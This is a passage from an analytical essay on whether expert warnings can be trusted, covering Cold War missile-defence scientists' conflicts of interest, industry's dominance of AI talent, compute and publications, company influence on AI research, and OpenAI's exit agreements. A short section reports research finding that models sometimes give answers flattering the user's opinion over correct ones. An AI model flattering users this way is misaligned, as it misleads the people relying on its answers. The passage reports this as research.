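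Bernstein also questions Wilson's account of the authors' motives. Wilson admits that it is hard to say why they accepted the editors' changes, but then writes that they "seem to have calculated" that they could become public opponents without giving up their status as insiders. Bernstein finds no document showing such a calculation. A simpler explanation is that they had mixed views. He points out that in the published article they claimed only that countermeasures could make a defence less effective, whereas *Scientific American* advertised the article as showing that countermeasures would nullify it. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein (no relation) noted in 1980 that the authors thought a defence might work for a single point such as a missile site. On this reading, the editors strengthened the article's claims without having to reverse its authors' beliefs.

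Barton Bernstein says there seems to be no sign that Richard Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952, which contradicts the claim that he had such contracts in 1968. But Garwin, one of the best-known models of the independent scientist, drew a salary throughout from IBM, which sold computers to the military. Decades later he was still signing letters to the newsletter *Physics and Society* from IBM's research division, with a note that his views were not necessarily the company's.

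Bernstein does not deny the payments to Bethe, but asks why Wilson assumes that they often shaped Bethe's position. Bethe did not hide his consulting in later life, and the summary of a 1972 interview, the American Institute of Physics' *Hans Bethe* (1972), lists his consulting work from 1950 to 1970. But readers of the 1968 article needed to know about it at the time. Garwin's letter to the senators does not fill that gap, because he disclosed his own technical work for the government and could not speak for Bethe's private income.

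It is also unclear which way the money would have pushed Bethe. A company that hoped to build interceptors would have wanted him to support Sentinel, while one that made missiles might have been glad to see the defence fail. If Wilson is right that the common interest was in more research, an article against deployment did the contractors little harm. But this argument is difficult to test, because it fits almost any position Bethe might have taken.

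Historians still disagree about how independent the atomic scientists were. Alex Wellerstein, in an endorsement for *Strange Stability*, agrees with Wilson that the defence complex effectively co-opted the liberal scientists who had set out to restrain it. Wilson's 2014 thesis is less critical. It describes arms-control experts as both insiders and outsiders, who rallied with local residents against missile sites and also used their White House connections. The favourable history comes partly from the people it is about. For example, in their obituary *In Memoriam*, Garwin and von Hippel (2005) praised Bethe as a citizen-advocate against the arms race.

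New evidence may be slow to emerge because, Bernstein reports, the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers on national security grounds, including six of the documents that Wilson cites. Bernstein has asked Wilson and the *Bulletin* to put copies online. So far, Wilson has shown that the two men were closer to missile defence than many of their admirers realised. He has a reasonable case that Bethe had an undisclosed conflict of interest, and a much weaker one that either man deceived the public.

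### What inside access was worth

Garwin's ties to the government were part of what made him useful to its critics. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, often worked with him on weapons questions. In the group's *Memories of Dick Garwin*, a former colleague explains that without Garwin, officials would have dismissed the staff's calculations because the staff had not seen classified information, but that they could not say this about Garwin, who had seen all of it.

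Garwin kept this access even though he had angered the Nixon administration by criticising missile defence and a planned supersonic airliner. But Nixon abolished the advisory committee in 1973, and von Hippel, in Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, thinks Garwin's public opposition was probably an important reason. Later presidents lost a source of candid advice, and future advisers had another reason to keep their disagreements private.

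Ralph Lapp was a Manhattan Project physicist who had long worked for the Defense Department. Time's *Nuclear Weapons ABM Dangers* reported that he had cut his connections with all government projects and was "thus free to speak out". He called the decision to deploy missile defence political and warned that the system could harm the people it was supposed to protect. Nobody could accuse him of protecting a government contract, but he no longer saw new secret work, and officials could use that against him but not against Garwin.

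### Who was independent, and when

Few atomic scientists had first-hand knowledge, freedom to speak and no stake at the same time, and those who did could not count on that combination lasting.

| Who and when | First-hand knowledge | Freedom to speak | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation campaigners, 1945–46 | Recent, of the bomb | Considerable, within secrecy law | Little on the arms race, but a clear one on laws about their own research |
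| Condon, 1948–54 | Mainly of wartime work | He spoke openly and paid for it repeatedly | A government job until 1951, then one in industry |
| Oppenheimer, 1945–54 | Current | Limited by his role as an adviser | His influence in government |
| Oppenheimer after 1954 | Increasingly out of date | Greater, but still within secrecy law | Little that the government could take away |
| Pauling, 1957–63 | Of the science behind fallout, not of secret weapons work | Considerable, despite the Senate's questions | No obvious financial one |
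| Garwin, 1968–69 | Current | Considerable, within secrecy law | A salary from IBM and a role as an adviser; outside contracts unproven |
| Bethe, 1968 | Current | Considerable, within secrecy law | Paid consulting for defence companies |
| Lapp, late 1960s | Increasingly out of date | Considerable, within secrecy law | No government contracts |

The young campaigners of 1945 and 1946 come closest to the popular image. They had just left the project, so their knowledge was fresh. Most had not yet become advisers or applied for military grants, and the loyalty programme had not begun.

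By the 1950s a physicist who wanted current knowledge of weapons usually needed a clearance, which the government could withdraw. Garwin and Bethe accepted that dependence and still criticised a major weapons programme in public. Officials who disagreed with them had the same secret information and could reply. Readers could check much of the argument about decoys and radar without trusting either man, because it rested on published physics.

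## How far industry dominates AI talent, compute and publications

AI researchers now usually need a job at a company to work on the most capable models, much as physicists once needed a clearance to keep up with nuclear weapons. By the latest counts, companies make more than nine in ten of the best-known new models but write about one in nine AI research papers.

### Models

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), and companies and universities made another five together. Universities made one on their own, and other organisations made two. OpenAI had 19 models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

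Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps data on AI, chooses the models by hand. A model can qualify by beating the previous best result on a task, attracting many citations or being historically important. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not exhaustive.

These criteria favour large models. More computing power usually improves a model's scores, so the developer with the biggest training run has the best chance of setting a record. Models from 2025 have also had little time to collect citations, so records probably matter more among recent entries. A doctoral student's small model, trained to find out why language models make a certain mistake, is unlikely to qualify, however much other researchers learn from it. The single university model of 2025 therefore suggests that universities can rarely build something that competes with the companies' best, but it is poor evidence of how much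 they contribute to AI research.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) partly checked for this bias in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Some of them worked at Epoch, and they used an earlier list of about 650 models, which also admitted models that had many users or a notable deployment. These two criteria favor companies, since universities mostly don't have customers, so the researchers ignored them. They still found that teams with only company researchers trained about 81% of the large models of 2022.

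Outsiders can learn a lot about a company's model if the company lets them examine it. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, which lets outsiders send questions to a model and collect its answers but not look inside it. The next most common choice was to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download and modify. But developers kept back the training code, the program that produced the weights, for 80 of the 95 models and released it as open source for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code.

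Companies have become more secretive in other ways too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the size of several of their largest models, how much data they trained them on or how long the training took. Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much the major AI companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The average can also fall because the raters add new companies or ask harder questions, so the drop does not prove that every company disclosed less, and the missing training code is stronger evidence of secrecy.

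### Talent

The share of new AI doctorate holders from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% by 2020. A 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson made these figures well known. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out".

The education chapter of Stanford HAI's report continues the series to 2024 using the Taulbee Survey, which asks computing departments in the United States and Canada where their new PhDs went. The table covers AI graduates who took a job in one of three sectors.

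| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Since 2022, the number of graduates entering industry has stayed nearly flat, but industry's share has fallen by 12 percentage points. Universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates. Stanford HAI reports the fall in industry's share in the body of the chapter, but wrongly writes in the highlights that the share "has stayed flat" and that all of the growth went to academia. Another chart in the chapter puts industry's share for 2024 at 62.75%, because it also counts graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation.

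Stanford HAI thinks these numbers challenge the story of a "brain drain" from universities, but newer data make this look premature, as the turn towards universities may have lasted only a couple of years. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers doctorates from the academic year 2024–25. Industry's share of new US doctorate holders in all computing fields fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share dropped from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. AI graduates may have behaved differently from the rest, but AI and machine learning are the most common specialities in the group.

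The survey has several weaknesses:

- Some departments don't reply. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) gives an average response rate of 73% for US institutions.
- Departments often lose track of their graduates. In 2025 they did not know what kind of job 578 of 2,093 US doctorate holders had taken, according to the Computing Research Association.
- It records first jobs. Someone who starts in a temporary university post and joins a company two years later still counts as a gain for academia.

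The last point matters most here, because the people with the most authority to warn the public are usually well past their first job. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed researchers through their careers by linking publication records to US Census Bureau data on employers and earnings. It tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

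AI researchers began moving from universities to companies in greater numbers around 2017, the year Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. Young researchers who joined large, established firms account for much of the increase. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, which uses a different database, also finds that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to move.

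Pay is an obvious reason. According to the summary, top 1% earnings in industry were $595,000 in 2001 and later rose to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. It is easy to misread whether these figures are thresholds or averages, but the gap is clear. Researchers who moved permanently to industry earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia.

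These data are good on careers but stop in 2019, before the founding of Anthropic and the release of ChatGPT. They also include only people who have published, so they miss company engineers who have trained important models without writing a paper. Industry's true share of the people who know how to build such models is therefore probably higher than 68%.

It is also not always clear whether a researcher belongs to industry or academia. By July 2026 Alexander Imas had joined Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek had joined Anthropic. All three had published research on the economics of advanced AI and were on leave from their universities, as Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports. Akcigit and colleagues also found that AI academics earned a growing share of their income from second jobs. A professor with a company contract can appear in the statistics as an academic, much as Bethe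 appeared to readers in 1968 as a physicist from Cornell.

### Compute

Besiroglu and colleagues measured the gap in computing power by tracking who trained large models, which they defined as those trained with more compute than about three-quarters of their contemporaries. University teams trained around 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s.

The difference is greatest for models that learn from huge amounts of unlabelled data, as language models do. The largest such model that an academically led team had trained was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model from 2020. Its developers used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a former Manhattan Project site, but the training took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone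 made one.

A university that matched the largest training run today would soon fall behind if it could never afford a bigger one. From the early 2010s, the compute used in a typical notable training run doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. If that rate continued, the university's run would be 25% the size of the largest after one year, 6% after two, and 1% after about three years and four months.

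The data in this study end in 2022, and later estimates are less certain because the leading companies no longer report their training compute. Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware a company used, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. If neither is public, Epoch compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. In Stanford HAI's charts, companies still have the largest training runs through 2025. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, mostly because of the big cloud companies' data centres and demand from frontier developers.

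To see what typical academics have to work with, Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the hardware that researchers described in papers at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with at least one company author reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Around 30% of them had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, but some had only ordinary hardware. The comparison probably understates the gap because it leaves out work that companies never published and projects that academics gave up for lack of chips.

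The same researchers tested whether academics retreat from subjects that need a lot of compute. They listed terms common in abstracts about very large models, such as "GPU" (a chip used in training), "billion" and "distributed computing", and looked for them in about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 across 25 subfields of machine learning. Purely academic teams wrote a smaller share of the papers where these terms were more common. A 10% rise in the terms was associated with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share, and a 2.76% fall in language modelling.

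Suppose academics alone write 70% of the papers in a subfield. If the 1.73% is a relative change, a 10% rise in compute terms would go with a fall in that share to about 68.8%. Over the decade, these terms became 33% more common in industry abstracts, and a rise of that size would go with a fall to about 66% if the relationship held. Either fall is small compared with the collapse in academia's share of large models.

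It is also only a correlation. Companies may prefer subjects that they can turn into products, and these may happen to need more compute. The list of terms is also crude, since it includes "size", "days" and "costs", which appear in papers for many reasons, though the researchers say that other reasonable lists gave broadly the same result. The result is consistent with the idea that a shortage of chips keeps academics out of some subjects, but it can't rule out that many academics would rather work on something else.

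Universities are unlikely to close the gap with their own money. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026). The comparison is rough, because DeepMind's spending covers salaries as well as chips and universities have other funding. Several governments now offer researchers shared computers, but Chesterman and Loy still conclude that universities cannot compete at the frontier.

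### Publications

Universities still publish far more AI papers than companies do. Stanford HAI used a computer program to identify about 258,000 AI publications from 2024 in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. Academic institutions produced 68.1% of them, government institutions 12.4%, companies 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%. In the United States, companies produced about a quarter.

This count covers only work in English and leaves out papers whose authors' institutions are unknown. Those papers could be numerous, since the database had no country for 39% of the 2024 papers. The count also weights all papers equally, so a paper that applies a ten-year-old method to photographs of wheat counts as much as the first description of a new kind of model.

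Conferences are a better place to look for influential work, because AI researchers usually present their main results there. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) covers conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Purely academic teams wrote most of them, and their papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways. But papers by purely industrial teams attracted more attention. Among papers from 2015, the industrial ones were about 74% more likely to be in the most-cited tenth after five years.

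Many papers have authors from both academia and industry, so industry's measured share of publications depends on how these papers are counted. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, examined about 9,000 papers from a website that linked AI papers to their code. Purely academic papers were the largest group, and company researchers appeared mostly in mixed teams. Counting only all-company papers therefore misses most of industry's part in the literature.

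The same problem affects the latest figures for the most-cited papers. In Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, industry's number fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. But the six include only papers that companies wrote without university partners, because joint papers have their own category. Counting joint papers, Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. Citations to recent papers are still accumulating, so the ranking may change.

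Even so, industry's papers became less prominent in this ranking while its share of notable models rose. One possible reason is that companies now publish less of what they learn. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that publishing can help a company recruit researchers or impress investors, but can also let rivals copy its work. The risk of copying probably matters more as the commercial value of AI grows. The ranking alone can't show that companies are publishing less, because academics may have written more of the papers that others found useful.

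Akcigit and colleagues found more direct evidence that company researchers share less. Researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year afterwards, while their patents rose by 530%. Some presumably had new duties that left no time for papers. They still disclosed some of their work, since a patent has to describe an invention publicly, but a patent does not usually help an outsider judge whether a model is safe.

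Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar difference in whether researchers released their code. Among 94 sampled NeurIPS papers that introduced a new model, about 81% of the all-academic teams published their code. The estimated rate for an all-company team was about 32 percentage points lower, or roughly 49%. With only 94 papers this estimate is imprecise, but the difference is unlikely to be pure chance. The sample includes only papers that employers allowed researchers to publish, where permission was required, so it leaves out any work that companies kept entirely to themselves.

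Companies dominate most clearly in record-setting results. Liang and colleagues counted 25 state-of-the-art language and vision models from industry teams in 2022 and two from academic teams. Their criteria resemble Epoch AI's, so their count is not really independent confirmation of the figures for notable models. Industry's dominance is less clear in science prizes. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker of the University of Washington.

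### Who has first-hand knowledge

None of these measures counts the people who have trained or tested a frontier model. That group must be much smaller than "industry", which also includes AI researchers at banks, carmakers and small software firms. A machine learning specialist at an insurance company knows no more about OpenAI's next model than a professor does. Employees of the same frontier company may also know very different things. Employment figures cannot show whether AI companies restrict what their staff know, as the Army did at Oak Ridge.

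Outsiders have some first-hand knowledge too. Anyone can test a model that a company offers through an API, and a university team can study the inside of a model whose weights are public. Some of these open models are quite good. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters. An outside critic who says that a released model gives dangerous advice may therefore have evidence as good as any employee's. But for unreleased models and the training of closed ones, the public depends on insiders or on whatever the company lets outsiders see.

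The choice of measure also matters for Goldman's test of counting how many experts agree. Census data show that 68% of American AI researchers worked in industry, while publication data show that 68% of AI papers came from academia. A poll of American AI researchers would therefore mostly record the opinions of company employees, while a poll of people who publish AI papers would mostly record those of academics. A newspaper could report either result as the opinion of AI researchers.

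None of these shares measures bias. A scientist who leaves Stanford for Google is then counted under industry instead of academia, with the same beliefs as before. People who think AI is dangerous may avoid the companies or join one in the hope of making it safer, and readers can't tell which from the totals. A company that withholds its training code may be hiding a safety problem or only protecting itself from competitors. To judge how far to trust a particular researcher, one would need to know what that person has seen, what financial interests they hold and what agreements they have signed.

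## Whether company money changes what AI researchers study and say

Companies employ most American AI researchers and train nearly all of the best-known models, but they could do both without changing anyone's conclusions. Several studies have measured how company-funded research differs from other research in its topics and in how often other researchers cite it. There is much less evidence that company money changes what scientists say, and most of that evidence comes from leaks, individual disputes and other industries.

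### What company-funded papers look like

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) sorts about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funders their authors thanked. Companies funded 4% of the papers published in 2016, 11% of those published in 2020 and 9% of those published in 2022.

| Funder | Papers | Median citations | h-index | Average age of the work cited |
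|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 4.79 years |
| Public or nonprofit body | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4.92 years |
| None named | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 5.03 years |

The study's headline figure is that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The company-funded group's h-index was 570, meaning that 570 of its papers had at least 570 citations each. The comparison is unfair because larger groups tend to have a higher h-index, so a publicly funded paper needed 893 citations to count, while a company-funded one needed 570. The median is a better measure, and it is still about twice as high for company-funded papers as for publicly funded ones.

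The other differences are small. The share of citations going to company-funded papers was about two percentage points higher in company-funded papers than the average for all three groups, which Gnewuch and Ruas call insularity. But both of the other groups favoured papers from their own group even more. The preference for recent work amounts to about three months. The correlation between funding and citations is 0.133, which the study treats as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, so it is under 2%.

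Acknowledgements are also an imperfect record of who paid. They can leave out free computing power, and a paper by Google employees who thanked no funder would probably count as unfunded. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) looked at employers instead. They found a company author on 27.65% of papers about language processing, and on more than a third of those from 2024. They count every such paper as having a conflict of interest, which seems too broad, since a company may have no stake in whether readers believe a paper about Finnish grammar.

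### Which topics companies choose

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) used software to sort papers posted online up to August 2020 into several hundred topics. The variety of topics grew after 2012 and levelled off around 2017. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those involving companies covered a narrower range than the rest on every measure. Companies did more work on advertising, product recommendations and computer hardware, and less on health, law and ethics.

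However, when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations, they found that research at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon was among the narrowest, alongside research at Google and Microsoft. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that company money isn't the only thing that narrows research. The leading universities may have picked up the companies' interests, or everyone at the front of the field may have been pursuing the same promising method.

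These data predate ChatGPT, but *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, with universities concentrating on efficiency, robustness and theory, and companies on applications and running large models.

Safety research matters more for public warnings. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI as being about safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Most of this work deals with models before their release. Universities produced most of the research on bias against particular groups.

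The same researchers searched all the papers for words connected with harm from the everyday use of AI, such as misinformation, medicine, finance, persuasion and copyright. They found such words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. By this measure, the universities did only slightly better than the companies, which the researchers accuse of severe neglect.

The gap also varies by subject. After adjusting for shared authorship, universities had 53 papers on misinformation and companies had eight. On factual and coding errors, universities had 28 and companies had 24. Companies published fewer than half as many papers overall, so these errors made up about twice as large a share of their output. This fits a commercial explanation quite well, since customers notice when a product gets things wrong.

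Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' choice of topics on both commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises the risk of human extinction. They measured the topics but inferred the causes. The distinction between the causes matters because a researcher who joined a company because she feared losing control of AI would probably study alignment whoever paid her. The companies may also study harms from the use of their products without publishing the results, since they hold the usage records.

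The work on future dangers also had gaps. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and found none specifically about the safety of many AI systems interacting with one another. People who rely on company scientists for warnings will hear most about the dangers those scientists study.

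### How a field can change without anyone lying

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry can distort a science even if every researcher in it is honest. A company can choose which of its own studies to publish, which outside scientists to fund, and who gets its data and on what terms. Most of the paper's examples come from social media, tobacco and medicine rather than AI.

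One of these mechanisms is called industrial selection. Drug companies once funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The funding made some of these scientists prominent, which gave their methods more influence.

Suppose a companion chatbot makes some users lonelier over several years, and 100 honest laboratories study it. Fifty run experiments lasting a few weeks, and only 10% of their studies detect the harm because it builds up slowly. The other fifty follow users for years, and 60% of their studies detect it.

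1. Without company money, each laboratory publishes one study a year. Five of the short studies and 30 of the long ones find harm, or 35% of the total.
2. The company then funds the laboratories that run short experiments, perhaps because it sincerely thinks experiments are better science. Each of them now publishes four studies a year. Twenty of their 200 studies find harm, as do 30 of the 50 long ones, so the total falls to 20%.
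3. The funded laboratories train more students, who go on to run laboratories of their own. Eventually 80 of the 100 laboratories run short experiments, and only 44 of 340 studies a year find harm, or 13%.

The chatbot is as harmful as before, and nobody has changed a method or hidden a result. A reader who counts studies will be misled, but can still see 10% and 60% by comparing the two methods. A foundation worried about AI could likewise raise the share of alarming studies by funding only the methods most likely to detect danger.

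In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), the same four researchers, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Almost half had an author who had recently worked for, written with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% of the papers disclosed any such tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

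Papers about people sharing misinformation had company ties more often than other papers, and papers about how platforms work had them less often. This pattern would be expected if companies preferred research that blames users. The researchers say they can't tell whether companies changed scientists' interests or supported scientists whose interests already suited them, though industrial selection requires only the second.

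Honest outside researchers can also be misled when a company controls the data. Academics worked with Meta on experiments on how its platforms influenced the 2020 US election. The first readers of the work didn't know that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study. Meta may have had good reasons to do this before an election, but the results may not apply to its platforms in ordinary times.

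The evidence that companies suppress research is more direct, but it depends on leaks. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company suppressing research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Such leaks can show that a company kept worrying findings private, but not how often companies do so. AI companies have similar opportunities to suppress research, because their partnerships with universities typically require company approval before publication, according to Strauss and colleagues.

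### Whittaker's comparison with the Cold War

Meredith Whittaker, who protested inside Google in 2018, thinks that researchers depend on companies for much more than grants. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control, rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Universities need these resources to study modern AI, so the companies gain influence over what the public learns about it. Whittaker compares this to the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters, and she thinks technology companies now sideline their critics in much the same way.

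The comparison works well for dependence on equipment but less well for dependence on grants. In 1949, the military and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied nearly all federal money for physical science at universities. Companies funded about 10% of the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied for 2018 to 2022, and public and nonprofit bodies funded 51%. Although the physics figure is a share of dollars and the AI figures are shares of papers, AI academics clearly have more choice of funders than the physicists did, and a company cannot take away a critic's passport or security clearance.

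Whittaker also seems to underrate the science. The language-model design that Google researchers published in 2017 was a new technique as well as a way to use more computing power. However, its origin at Google supports her point about where the resources are.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Critics most often cite the case of Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on the ethics of AI until December 2020. She and several colleagues had written a paper about large language models, which Google was building. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned about the models' environmental harm and about prejudice in training data too large for anyone to check. It also argued that the pursuit of larger models was drawing researchers away from cheaper approaches. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees.

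Gebru says Google fired her. She had asked who objected to the paper and why, and had written that she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. Google said it was accepting her resignation and ended her employment immediately. It also cited an email in which she had criticised its diversity efforts to colleagues. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, though the company required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

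In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Klinger and colleagues attribute both departures to Google's opposition to the paper, as the company's critics do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract published work, but the paper was not published until March 2021, after Gebru had left.

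Both sides agree that Google did not want its employees' names on the paper as it stood. Dean's complaint about missing research might have been fair, but academic conferences have their own reviewers to catch such faults, so it doesn't fully explain why Google stepped in. A commercial motive is plausible but unproven. Google failed to suppress the paper, which became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Colleagues who saw this may have become more cautious about what they wrote, but that would be very hard to measure.

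### Joint papers and self-criticism

Teams that mix company and university researchers are often successful. In Liang and colleagues' data, they were the most likely to write highly cited papers, though their lead over purely academic teams shrank by about a third once the researchers adjusted for team size, seniority, field and year. But their work was less novel than the academic teams', and the mixed teams with company researchers as first and last authors attracted the most citations. Houssard likewise found that mixed teams did better with both papers and code, and that their questions and practices leaned towards industry's. So companies probably contribute something useful, but their academic partners may end up working on what the companies care about.

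Companies also publish research that makes their own products look bad. Strauss and colleagues, who are generally critical of the companies, cite several examples from Anthropic. One paper found that human raters and the models trained to imitate them sometimes chose convincing answers that flattered the user's opinion over correct answers. Another found that more training on human preferences could make some behaviour worse, for instance by making a model express stronger political views. In 2025 Anthropic also reported that people had used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, to develop malware and to run networks of fake social media accounts.

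These papers are good evidence that working for a company does not prevent all criticism, and they give outsiders something to check. They are weaker evidence of general openness. Flattery is a problem for every company's models, so a company that studies it can look more careful than its rivals. Readers also can't see which studies a company chose not to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals require independent ethical approval for companies' studies of people, perhaps with public registration. This would at least give outsiders an idea of how many studies go unpublished.

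A correlation with company funding does not prove bias. A company may fund people who are already successful, and other researchers may cite its papers because they describe useful tools. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a popular program that came from Meta and is used to build AI models. None of the studies of AI papers described here tests whether company funding makes a researcher more likely to call a product safe. Medical researchers have come closer, with work such as the comparison of cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites. A similar test for AI would need many studies of one question, such as whether chatbots make people lonelier, and reliable information about each study's funding and methods.

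## What contracts, shares and whistleblower law allow AI employees to say

Many former OpenAI employees had signed a contract that forbade them to criticise the company or mention the contract itself. Until this became public in May 2024, outsiders could reasonably have guessed from how rarely former employees criticised the company that they had little to complain about. What AI employees can say depends on such agreements, on when they can sell their shares, and on whistleblower laws that legislators mostly wrote for people who report crimes.

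### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, as Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI was a private company, so its staff held units in a holding company and could sell them only when OpenAI arranged a sale. Company documents that Piper published a few days later contained two threats:

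- Cancellation. A departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release or lose their vested units. The papers that OpenAI sent out with the release contained the ban on criticism.
- Exclusion from sales. OpenAI could decide who took part in its share sales. One former employee hired a lawyer and refused the first agreement, and OpenAI then told him that he would be shut out of future sales unless he signed.

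In at least two cases, employees had seven days to sign the papers. When one asked for another week, OpenAI replied that it required a signature by the original deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". In return for their silence, OpenAI offered these people only shares that they had already earned.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first report. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. He signed the holding company's April 2023 documents, which contain the cancellation clauses. He may have done so without reading them closely, but another executive admitted that the provision dated from 2019 and that staff had noticed it about a month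 before that report.

Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard papers and released people who had already agreed to it, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret, so they could not describe an unpublished safety test to explain why they thought the company was reckless.

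Outsiders could not easily tell how many people OpenAI had released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online essay written soon afterwards, pointed out that few had publicly confirmed their release. The essay took the idea of a "canary" from companies that post a notice saying they have never received a secret demand for customer data, and remove it if they do. A former employee who was free to criticise OpenAI could likewise say so, and readers could draw their own conclusions about those who didn't. Piper thought that OpenAI had released nearly everyone and that most had simply not announced it.

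The secrecy of the agreement probably misled the public more than the ban did, because from 2019 to 2024 people could not have known to discount the silence of former OpenAI staff.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose it. The newspaper also quoted him as saying that OpenAI's leaders were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build human-level AI, in a passage reproduced in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

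Few warnings about AI are as clearly statements against interest as Kokotajlo's. He could have kept the money by staying quiet, and he turned it down before he had any reason to expect OpenAI to back down. OpenAI later promised to leave vested units alone, including his, but his sincerity depends on what he expected when he refused. His refusal is better evidence that he was sincere than that he was right. He was well placed to see how OpenAI's managers treated safety, but whether they were reckless also depends on how dangerous the technology is, and many colleagues with the same access disagreed with him.

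### The "Right to Warn" letter

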